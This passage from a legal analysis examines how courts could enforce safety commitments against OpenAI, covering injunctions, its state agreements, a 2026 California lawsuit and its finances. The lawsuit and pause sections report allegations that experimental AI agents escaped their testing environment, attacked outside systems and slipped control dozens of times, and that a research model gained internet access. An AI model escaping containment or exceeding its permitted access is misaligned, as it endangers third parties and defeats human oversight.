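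The rule is strict because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt, with daily fines or jail. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), a judge had ordered a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's award. The union's lawyer asked what that meant and got no clear answer. After another work stoppage, the judge fined the union $100,000 a day. The Supreme Court reversed because the order did not state what the union had to do. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Court confirmed that judges should not hold someone in civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" that the conduct was wrongful.

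An order to put "safety first" would leave plenty of doubt about what the company had to do. Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes gives dangerous help, and the company delays its release for two weeks and fixes most of the problem. Some experts would say the company had put safety first, and others would say it should have waited until it had fixed everything. A judge could not fairly hold the company in contempt for acting on either view.

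Rule 65(d) does not apply in California's state courts, but judges there also refuse to punish people for disobeying an unclear order.

Musk would have had trouble justifying a safety order as well as specifying its terms. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had kept most evidence about AI safety out of the trial, so she had little basis for finding that OpenAI tested its models badly or for deciding how it should test them.

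### Why judges avoid running businesses

In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to make Safeway reopen a Sheffield supermarket that it had closed in breach of its lease. Lord Hoffmann worried that the landlord and Safeway would keep returning to court over whether Safeway was running the shop properly. He was more willing to order someone to achieve a result, such as repairing a building, because a judge can inspect the finished work. The decision does not bind American judges, but they have similar concerns.

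American courts sometimes supervise companies for years. Judge Harold Greene oversaw the 1982 settlement that broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly, and the regional phone companies needed his permission to enter certain new businesses until Congress replaced the arrangement in 1996. But AT&T had agreed to the settlement, and the Justice Department had staff to study each request. Musk, a competitor, sued OpenAI and wanted the court to supervise it over its objection.

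His proposal was also very broad. OpenAI releases models and features many times a year, and almost any of them could affect safety or the benefit of humanity. If Musk could challenge each one, the judge would be deciding when OpenAI could release its products.

### When openness and safety conflict

OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation committed it to trying to open-source its technology "when applicable". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, cannot take them back if somebody finds a dangerous use. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards.

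After a serious security incident in July 2026, OpenAI said it was "further controlling access to model weights", according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). An injunction requiring open research might have forced OpenAI to relax that control, and so to choose between two of the commitments Musk wanted the court to enforce.

A judge could avoid the conflict by ordering OpenAI to publish its safety research, such as its test methods and results, but not its model weights. Musk could fairly reply that OpenAI also has commercial reasons for secrecy. The judge might therefore require OpenAI to explain to an independent expert why releasing a particular model would be unsafe.

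### Rewriting "safety-first" as an order

An order specific enough to enforce might read like this:

1. The company must not give outside users access to a new model until 14 days after the Safety and Security Committee receives a written report on its tests.
2. The report must cover hacking, biological weapons and attempts to evade human control, and must list any planned test that the company did not finish.
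3. The company must not release the model unless a majority of the committee has voted for release and recorded its reasons.
4. The company must not test a model's hacking ability on computers with access to the public internet.
5. The company must tell the court's monitor about any breach of these terms within 72 hours.

The order would also have to define what counts as a new model, perhaps by the computing power used to train it. Otherwise the company could call a release an update and skip the tests.

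A judge could use dates, records and votes to check whether the company followed these terms. Releasing a model ten days after the report would break the order even if the model proved harmless. But the company could obey every term and still release a dangerous model, because the committee could read an alarming report and vote for release anyway.

To prevent that, the judge could set a limit on the test results themselves, such as how often a model may give dangerous help. But the judge would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, with less expertise than the people bound by the order. The tests might also be out of date within months. Federal judges can modify an injunction when circumstances change, but this one would need frequent changes.

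The penalties would need to be large. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, or about 0.04 percent of the company's March 2026 valuation. The company might lose more than that by delaying an important model. Under Rule 65(d), an injunction also binds officers and employees who know about it, and executives might worry more about being held in contempt personally than about a fine on the company.

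### What OpenAI promised California

In its October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI already accepted some duties that are nearly this specific. The agreement has no end date, neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

The agreement is a contract, not a court order, so breaking it is not contempt. The state would first have to sue, prove a breach and persuade a judge to order OpenAI to comply. The judge could punish OpenAI only if it then disobeyed.

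The state might also have to argue about who made the promises. The only parties to the document are the attorney general and the Foundation, though many of its terms concern the company. A judge could order the Foundation to use its power over the company's board to make the company comply. OpenAI might reply that the document calls its terms "representations" and that some only describe the deal at closing. That would be a weak defense for terms that clearly continue after closing, such as the requirement for annual reports, since the document introduces them with the words "It is therefore agreed".

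The table separates what a court could check from what the agreement leaves to the boards.

| Term | What a court could check | What the boards decide |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors while it holds its Class N shares | Whether the Foundation kept that power | Whom to appoint, and whether to give up the shares |
| The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or amend its governance guidelines | Whether approval came first | Whether to approve |
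| The company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Whether the rule is in the company's certificate, and whether records show directors weighing profit | What serves the mission |
| The Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt releases | Whether the company obeyed the committee | Whether to intervene |
| The Foundation gives the attorney general 21 days' notice of four kinds of change | Whether a complete notice arrived in time | Whether to make the change |
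| Most of the company's directors must be independent | Whether a majority are employees or managers | Whether a director's other interests could affect their judgment |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | Whether it published a report | What counts as progress |

The terms on the left are easier to enforce when they require a document, a vote or a date than when they depend on the quality of a decision, as most safety questions do.

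### Can a court tell why directors made a decision?

The mission-only rule for safety and security issues goes further than ordinary company law. Suppose delaying a model for three months would cost the company $5 billion. If the delay is a safety issue, the directors are not allowed to weigh that loss to shareholders when deciding whether to delay.

The directors could still reach the same decision for a different reason. OpenAI (2025) promised in a letter to California's attorney general that the company's mission would be the same as the Foundation's, which is to benefit humanity. Directors could honestly believe that the $5 billion would pay for valuable research, or that a delay would help a less careful competitor. A judge could act if the minutes showed directors discussing the share price, but would find it much harder to act if they showed directors discussing the competitor.

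The agreement does not define safety issues, so directors could also disagree about which issues qualify. For example, deciding how much computing power to give safety researchers looks like a safety issue, but it is also a budget decision.

The OpenAI Report Card objects that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. This is a reasonable concern, but the agreement ties the mission to the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, so changing a statement elsewhere would not change the directors' legal duty.

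### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model's risks are below the company's own limits for stopping it. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and to give the attorney general a copy.

If the company released a model after the committee had told it to wait, the state would have a strong case. The Foundation could also sue the company under their contract. But the agreement allows the committee to intervene but doesn't require it to, so if the committee never met to discuss a model, or approved it after a careless review, the state would find it much harder to show that anyone had broken the agreement.

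The words about halting also refer only to releases. The July 2026 incident happened during testing, before OpenAI had released the models. The committee can probably stop a dangerous test, since it oversees development and can require safety measures, but the agreement does not mention this directly. The sample order above therefore covers both testing and release.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role", according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. He thought the committee's value would depend on who its members were, how active they were and their relationship with OpenAI. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters the committee needed more independence. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which belongs to a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits,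 saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people sit on both boards.

The agreement addresses those conflicts through annual training for directors who serve on both boards, to remind them of their duties to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. A court could check that it took place, but it seems a small safeguard against a conflict involving billions of dollars.

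The agreement does not require the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, although the OpenAI Report Card also states that it does. The closest term gives the Foundation a right to call on the company's staff and technology, but the Foundation's board would have to use that right. The agreement also does not require the company to keep any particular safety team. The Report Card counts four that OpenAI has dissolved in roughly two years.

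### Twenty-one days' warning

The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count.

The attorney general cannot veto the change, but the notice gives the state time to seek an injunction before the change takes effect. The notice requirement is probably the easiest part of the agreement to enforce, because a court would only need to check whether the company gave notice on time.

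But the 21-day rule does not cover model releases, ordinary funding rounds or cuts to safety research. The Foundation must tell the attorney general before it changes the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period, so one day's notice could be enough.

California also protected its right to act later, stating that the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". Its decision not to object depended on OpenAI having provided accurate information and omitted no material facts. If OpenAI had hidden something important, the state could argue that its non-objection no longer applied and ask a court to reverse the recapitalization. It would still have to prove that the deal was unlawful.

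### What Delaware added

Delaware's conditions overlap heavily with California's. Delaware requires advance notice of all significant changes in governance, a broader category than California's four. When it announced the conditions, the Delaware Department of Justice did not specify how many days' notice it requires.

Delaware may have the stronger means of enforcing some of these terms. The mission-only rule and the rights of the Class N shares are in the company's certificate of incorporation, a type of document that the state's Court of Chancery regularly interprets. If somebody tried to appoint a director in violation of the certificate, the court could declare the appointment invalid without having to consider whether OpenAI had kept a promise to a regulator.

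Another condition would be hard to enforce. It requires the company to use the principles in OpenAI's charter to carry out its mission. Under one of those principles, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. To enforce that, a judge would have to decide which competitors shared OpenAI's values and how close each was to building such a system, and the court would almost certainly defer to OpenAI on both.

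Delaware company law also requires directors to watch for serious dangers. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The state's supreme court let the case proceed because the board apparently had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. Two years later, the Court of Chancery applied similar reasoning to Boeing's board after two fatal 737 MAX crashes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

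A claimant must prove that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to monitor the danger or by knowingly ignoring warnings. OpenAI has a safety committee, so the first would be hard to prove. The second would depend on what its directors knew and what they did about it. The duty of oversight would give a court a reason to examine the directors' records, but it does not require directors to make the safest choice.

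### California goes to court

When the recapitalization closed, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings was pleased that OpenAI had committed to a structure "that requires primacy for safety and security". Just over a year later, Bonta wrote that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

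He had sued the Foundation and the company on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that experimental AI agents escaped from OpenAI's testing environment and attacked other organizations' systems, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards while testing powerful models, broke its internal policies, and misled the public about how carefully it supervised the tests.

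The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If true, this suggests that the meetings and "timely information" promised in the California agreement had not given the attorney general what he needed.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

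No court has ruled on the allegations. Other labs' similar problems do not make OpenAI's testing safe, but they may help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's standards. The state's claim that OpenAI misled the public does not depend on those standards.

### The orders California wants

The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, Boone reported. It also wants an end to the alleged nuisance and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reported that the state is seeking monetary damages too. He was probably referring loosely to the penalties, since the complaint's title does not mention damages and the Unfair Competition Law does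 not provide for them.

That law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A judge can forbid the practice, order the business to return money or property, and appoint a receiver. Anyone who intentionally breaks the injunction can owe up to $6,000 more for each violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 a violation. If a judge found that OpenAI had committed 100,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, or about 0.03 percent of the company's March 2026 valuation. An order to give up profits could cost much more. But under a state law that took effect in 2024, those profits would go to a fund for victims of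 consumer fraud, not to the Foundation.

The other claim is for public nuisance, an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right that the public shares. It doesn't require proof that anyone believed a misleading statement. A judge can order the defendant to remove the danger, a remedy called abatement, or to pay for removing it. In a California case over lead paint in older homes, a trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make the homes safe. An appeal court narrowed the order, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

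Nuisance is the less predictable claim. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it did not think nuisance law should regulate how companies make and sell products. That decision does not bind California courts, but OpenAI could make a similar argument about AI. It could also argue that it has fixed the problem, leaving nothing to abate. The state would point to later incidents and to OpenAI's own recent finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

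If the state wins, the judge will still have to write specific terms, and OpenAI has already suggested some. It has said it is isolating its tests more strictly, restricting internet access and monitoring its models more closely. The OpenAI Report Card notes that OpenAI also urged California's governor to add shutdown controls and independent audits to the state's AI safety law. OpenAI would struggle to argue that these measures are unworkable, but it could object to being the only developer ordered to take them.

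A settlement could have much the same terms. If the judge entered it as a judgment, the state could ask the court to hold OpenAI in contempt as soon as OpenAI broke it. Under the California agreement, the state would first have to sue for breach.

### Why not charity law?

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but no charity law. That omission does not show that Bonta thinks OpenAI kept its charitable promises, because he reserved his other legal rights in the 2025 agreement and still has time to bring most charity claims.

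States often use these laws against businesses. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT under laws including its own consumer protection and public nuisance statutes, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California would have had the same two claims even if OpenAI had always been an ordinary business, so the choice is weak evidence of Bonta's view of its charitable mission.

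The choice does make the case simpler. The state can focus on what OpenAI did in 2026 and what it told the public. It does not have to prove what the founders promised in 2015, whether Musk's donations created a trust, or who profited from the recapitalization. OpenAI also cannot defend itself by citing the attorneys general's review of the recapitalization, because they did not approve OpenAI's later testing in that review.

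Charity law would offer other remedies, such as removing directors. To obtain them, the attorney general would have to show that unsafe testing also breached the directors' duties or departed from the mission, and a dangerous mistake does not necessarily do either.

In a charity case, the attorney general would usually be trying to protect the Foundation's assets from the people who controlled it. In the November lawsuit, the Foundation is instead a defendant and could have to pay penalties out of charitable assets. But suing the Foundation has an advantage for safety, because an injunction could then bind the Safety and Security Committee as well as the company.

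The lawsuit could also produce evidence for a later charity case. If documents showed that the committee had tried to stop a test and the company had gone ahead anyway, the state could sue for breach of the California agreement. If the committee had received warnings and done nothing, the state could question whether its members had met their duties to the Foundation. If nobody had told the committee about the tests, the state would first have to ask why not, since the committee had the power to halt a release.

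## Which commercial commitments would stand in a court's way?

Any order a judge gave OpenAI would also affect other companies and people. Microsoft has a license to its technology, cloud providers have built data centers for it, investors have bought shares, and employees take part of their pay in shares. They can sue, stop supplying the company, refuse to invest or resign, though none of them can veto a court order. A judge deciding whether equitable relief was fair would have to consider how they would respond.

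### Microsoft as shareholder, licensee and supplier

Microsoft held 27 percent of the company after the 2025 recapitalization. If it bought no shares in the March 2026 round, its stake has probably fallen to about 23 percent. A court could cap the profits on those shares only if Microsoft were a party to the case.

Microsoft's license would outlast many of the orders a court might make. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that it can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though its license is no longer exclusive. Under the same terms, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and OpenAI's products will normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. If a court stopped only OpenAI from releasing models, Microsoft could argue that it was still free to sell the ones it already had.

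Reversing the 2025 recapitalization might strengthen Microsoft's position. In the deal that accompanied it, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's cloud business, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). If a judge canceled that deal along with the new shares, Microsoft could ask for the right back. The judge would then have to decide which of three successive sets of contract terms still applied.

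OpenAI also promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed that commitment a year later. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 30, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion.

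Microsoft is a creditor too, because OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion on June 30, according to Prior (2026). If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft could normally suspend the service, end the contract, and sue for the debt and its lost profit. But Corden (2026) estimated that around 70% of Microsoft's AI business depends entirely on OpenAI. Microsoft would therefore have a strong reason to negotiate before cutting OpenAI off, since doing so would put its own AI revenue at risk.

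### The computing contracts

OpenAI has roughly $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030, according to *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026). Some published totals are larger because they cover more years or include planned spending that OpenAI has not contracted for, which a supplier could not sue over. The $856 billion figure in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) comes from a presentation to investors.

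Besides Microsoft's, the largest publicly known contracts are with Oracle and Amazon. Oracle's 2025 contract was reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years when it was made. Amazon's began at $38 billion over seven years, and in February 2026 the companies added $100 billion over eight years.

An announced investment can shrink before it becomes binding. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as it built new data centers, but the two companies had signed only a letter of intent. The following February, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion.

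OpenAI's full contracts with its suppliers are not public, but large computing contracts often require the customer to pay for the agreed capacity even if it goes unused. If OpenAI's contracts have such terms, a court order to stop training models would not reduce what OpenAI owes. OpenAI could use the idle machines to serve customers, or try to rent them to someone else.

A court order might not excuse OpenAI from paying, either. Contract law can excuse a party from a promise if a government order makes keeping it impracticable and the party was not at fault. But a ban on training would not prevent OpenAI from paying for computers, and the court would probably have imposed the ban because OpenAI had done something wrong.

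If OpenAI abandoned a contract, the supplier could usually claim the losses it couldn't avoid through reasonable efforts to find another customer. Suppose OpenAI had promised to pay $10 billion a year for four years, and the supplier could rent the same machines to others for $7 billion a year. Ignoring interest and saved costs, the supplier could claim $12 billion. If demand had collapsed and the machines brought in only $2 billion a year, the claim would be $32 billion. OpenAI is such a large customer that its departure could itself push rents down.

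*OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt and spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in one quarter. It spent so little because its suppliers build and own most of the data centers it uses, in some cases with borrowed money. If OpenAI stopped paying its suppliers, some of the losses could fall on lenders that have no contract with OpenAI.

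### Can a court bind someone outside the case?

A judgment normally binds only the parties. In *Martin v. Wilks* (1989), the city of Birmingham, Alabama, had settled a discrimination lawsuit by agreeing to hire and promote more Black firefighters. White firefighters who had not been parties later sued over promotions made under the settlement. The Supreme Court let them proceed, even though they had known about the first case and not joined it. Congress later restricted such challenges in employment cases, but the general rule remains.

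Injunctions reach slightly further, because under Rule 65(d) someone who knows about an injunction may not actively help a defendant break it. If a judge banned OpenAI from training a certain model, Oracle could not knowingly help train it, but Oracle could still bill OpenAI for its computers.

Under section 5142, a claimant who wanted to cancel Oracle's contract would have to bring Oracle into the case. There are too many shareholders to name individually, but federal rules allow a claimant to sue them as a class, with a few representing the rest. Musk named Microsoft as a defendant, but not Oracle, Amazon or OpenAI's employees.

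A judge could change OpenAI's structure through an order that binds only the defendants, leaving everyone else to claim damages from the company. So a contract with an outsider doesn't usually prevent a court from acting, though it can make the order very expensive. The Foundation would bear part of that cost through its shares.

### Investors and employees

Ordinary shares do not give investors a right to their money back. But if a court restored the old profit caps, investors could argue that the company had misdescribed the shares or broken the agreements under which it sold them, and could ask to return the shares for a refund. Refunding the whole March 2026 round would probably take more cash than the company has.

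Investors have more power before they pay. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but kept the right to cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but would pay $35 billion of that only if certain conditions were met. A judge could hold an investor to a binding promise, but could not make anyone invest in the next round.

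Employees also have contracts, so if a court capped their shares, they could claim the lost value from the company. Even if they had no legal claim, the company might have to replace that value with cash or more shares to keep them from resigning. If a cap took $2 million from each of 1,000 important engineers, making up their losses would cost $2 billion, less than OpenAI's roughly $2.6 billion in stock pay for the third quarter of 2026.

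### A public offering

OpenAI has delayed going public until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Before it sells shares to the public, it must disclose any important lawsuit that could affect their value. A pending request to reverse the 2025 recapitalization could lower the share price or delay the sale.

After a listing, a court could still order the company to change the rights attached to its shares, but it could hardly work out what each past and present owner should repay. If the company hid a serious challenge to its structure, buyers would also have a claim against it, because federal securities law lets them sue over a materially false or incomplete offering document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A claimant who wants a court to change the share rights would therefore do better to act before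 the listing.

### How long would the money last?

OpenAI depends on investors because it spends about twice what it earns. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Including stock pay, which the adjusted figure leaves out, the loss was about $13.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*.

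Cash burn, the amount by which payments exceed receipts, is the better measure here than the operating loss, which can include bills a company has not yet paid and exclude things it has paid for in advance. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put OpenAI's cash burn at $45 billion for 2026 and another $40 billion for 2027.

Ehsan wrote that OpenAI has more than $100 billion in cash, but did not give a source. The figure is plausible. One estimate put OpenAI's cash at $17.5 billion early in 2026. Adding the $122 billion from March and $11 billion from this fall, then subtracting $45 billion for the year's cash burn, leaves about $105 billion. But that assumes investors have paid everything they promised in March. If Amazon has not paid its conditional $35 billion, the total is closer to $70 billion.

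The table shows how long $100 billion would last if the company could raise nothing more.

| Assumption | Cash burn per month | Months |
|---|---|---|
| The average for all of 2026 | $3.75 billion | 27 |
| The average for April to December 2026 | $4.6 billion | 22 |
| OpenAI's forecast for 2027 | $3.3 billion | 30 |
| Planned 2027 spending, but annual revenue stuck at $50 billion | $7.9 billion | 13 |

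The second row uses Ehsan's figure of $3.7 billion for the first quarter, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other nine months. The last row is the most relevant to a court order that kept new models off the market. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 assumes revenue will triple to about $105 billion. With cash burn of $40 billion, that implies spending of about $145 billion. If revenue stayed at the $50 billion annual rate OpenAI reported for the end of September, the shortfall would be $95 billion. In practice the company would cut its spending, and serving fewer customers would cost less, so 13 months is a pessimistic estimate.

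OpenAI was already having difficulty raising more money in late 2026. Ehsan reported that it sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had secured $11 billion. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors worried about how fast the company was using cash and how little they could see of its finances. OpenAI also plans to borrow, but it has no credit rating, which makes loans more expensive.

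### Who would be paid before the Foundation?

If the company became insolvent, a bankruptcy court would pay claims in roughly this order:

1. Lenders with security over particular property, up to the value of that property.
2. The costs of the bankruptcy itself, followed by certain wages and taxes.
3. Unsecured creditors, including Microsoft for its unpaid bills and other suppliers for broken contracts.
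4. Shareholders, including the Foundation.

Some shareholders might also rank ahead of others. Investors in private companies often negotiate a liquidation preference, which entitles them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the company's newer investors have one, the Foundation would be paid after them.

Suppose a court sold the business for $300 billion when the company owed secured lenders $50 billion and unsecured creditors $150 billion. Shareholders would be left with $100 billion, of which the Foundation would receive about $22 billion if all shares ranked equally. If the business sold for only $180 billion, the unsecured creditors would recover about 87 cents on the dollar and the Foundation would get nothing for its shares. Investors could not gain priority by claiming that the company misled them when they bought shares, because bankruptcy law ranks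 those claims no higher than the shares themselves.

A constructive trust over technology, won before the bankruptcy, would put the Foundation ahead of ordinary creditors. With only a money judgment against the company, it would normally rank alongside the suppliers, and a bankruptcy judge might move its claim below theirs if the Foundation had used its control of the company unfairly.

Insolvency would also threaten the Foundation's power to appoint the board. Creditors who were not paid in full could usually insist on a plan that canceled the existing shares, including the Foundation's Class N shares. A buyer of the business would choose its own directors. If the company tried to end Microsoft's license in bankruptcy, Microsoft could elect to keep using the technology it had licensed, as long as it kept paying any royalties.

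### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this. Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard the news only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

Three days later, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter. On November 21 OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, and three of those four directors left the board.

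Employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Their threat to move to Microsoft was credible because Microsoft had the computers and broad rights to OpenAI's technology. They could have continued much of their work there, leaving the board in charge of a company with almost no staff.

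The episode is strong evidence that a legal power to replace managers can achieve little if the staff and the main supplier support those managers. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a court. The directors gave almost no explanation and had no lasting successor ready. A judge would act after a trial, publish findings, and could plan for a successor. If the court found that an executive had cheated a charity, some employees might be less willing to follow that executive. But nobody could stop employees who still wanted to leave.

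### What OpenAI could not get back

California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable. Former employees may not take secret code or documents, but they can use their general skill and experience anywhere. Several of OpenAI's former leaders have started rival laboratories, and no order against OpenAI could return those people or what they have built. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, well above OpenAI's.

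Published research and model weights are equally hard to recover. OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and of two more open models in August 2025, and a judge could make it take down only its own copies. That would matter to a court trying to contain a dangerous model, but it is hardly a loss for critics who wanted OpenAI to be more open.

An order against OpenAI would also leave Google, Anthropic and Chinese developers free to continue. OpenAI could argue that stopping it would only shift customers and staff to companies that might be less careful. This is a serious objection to a long halt, but it depends on evidence about those companies. If judges accepted it without evidence, any AI developer could use it to avoid any safety order. The objection is also irrelevant to a claim that OpenAI's executives took money that belonged to the charity.

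### Pauses and renegotiated contracts

OpenAI has paused some of its most important work despite its commercial commitments. Axios reported that in August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

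All but the last day of the second pause fell in the third quarter, when revenue rose by almost 50 percent from the quarter before. Customers could keep using and paying for existing models while OpenAI paused work on new ones. The company's costs that quarter, excluding stock pay, were about $20.9 billion, or $227 million a day. Even if OpenAI had wasted every dollar it spent during those 11 days, it would have lost about $2.5 billion, and the real loss was surely much lower.

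OpenAI has also been able to renegotiate its contracts. It changed its terms with Microsoft in October 2025 and again in April 2026. The second agreement capped the revenue OpenAI had to share with Microsoft and let it sell all its products through other cloud providers. In return, Microsoft got a promise of $250 billion in Azure purchases in the first agreement and an end to its own revenue-share payments to OpenAI in the second. Suppliers would probably want similar concessions for letting OpenAI use less computing, but most would prefer a smaller contract to a bankrupt customer.

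A longer halt would cost more, mainly because sales would stop growing. Suppose OpenAI's annual revenue rate would otherwise rise steadily from $50 billion at the start of 2027 to $160 billion at the end, matching its forecast of $105 billion in revenue for the year. If a court stopped new models for six months and the rate stayed at $50 billion, the company would lose about $14 billion of revenue during the halt and more afterward while it caught up. With about $100 billion in cash, it could survive that if creditors and employees did not panic.

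The two pauses are therefore good evidence that a brief halt would not ruin OpenAI, but weak evidence of how investors would respond to a halt that OpenAI did not control. OpenAI chose when to stop and could restart when it was satisfied with its fixes. If a court ordered the halt, investors would not know whether the judge would extend it or an appeals court would lift it. A judge could reduce that uncertainty by letting OpenAI keep selling existing products and stating in advance which tests it had to pass before it could resume training.
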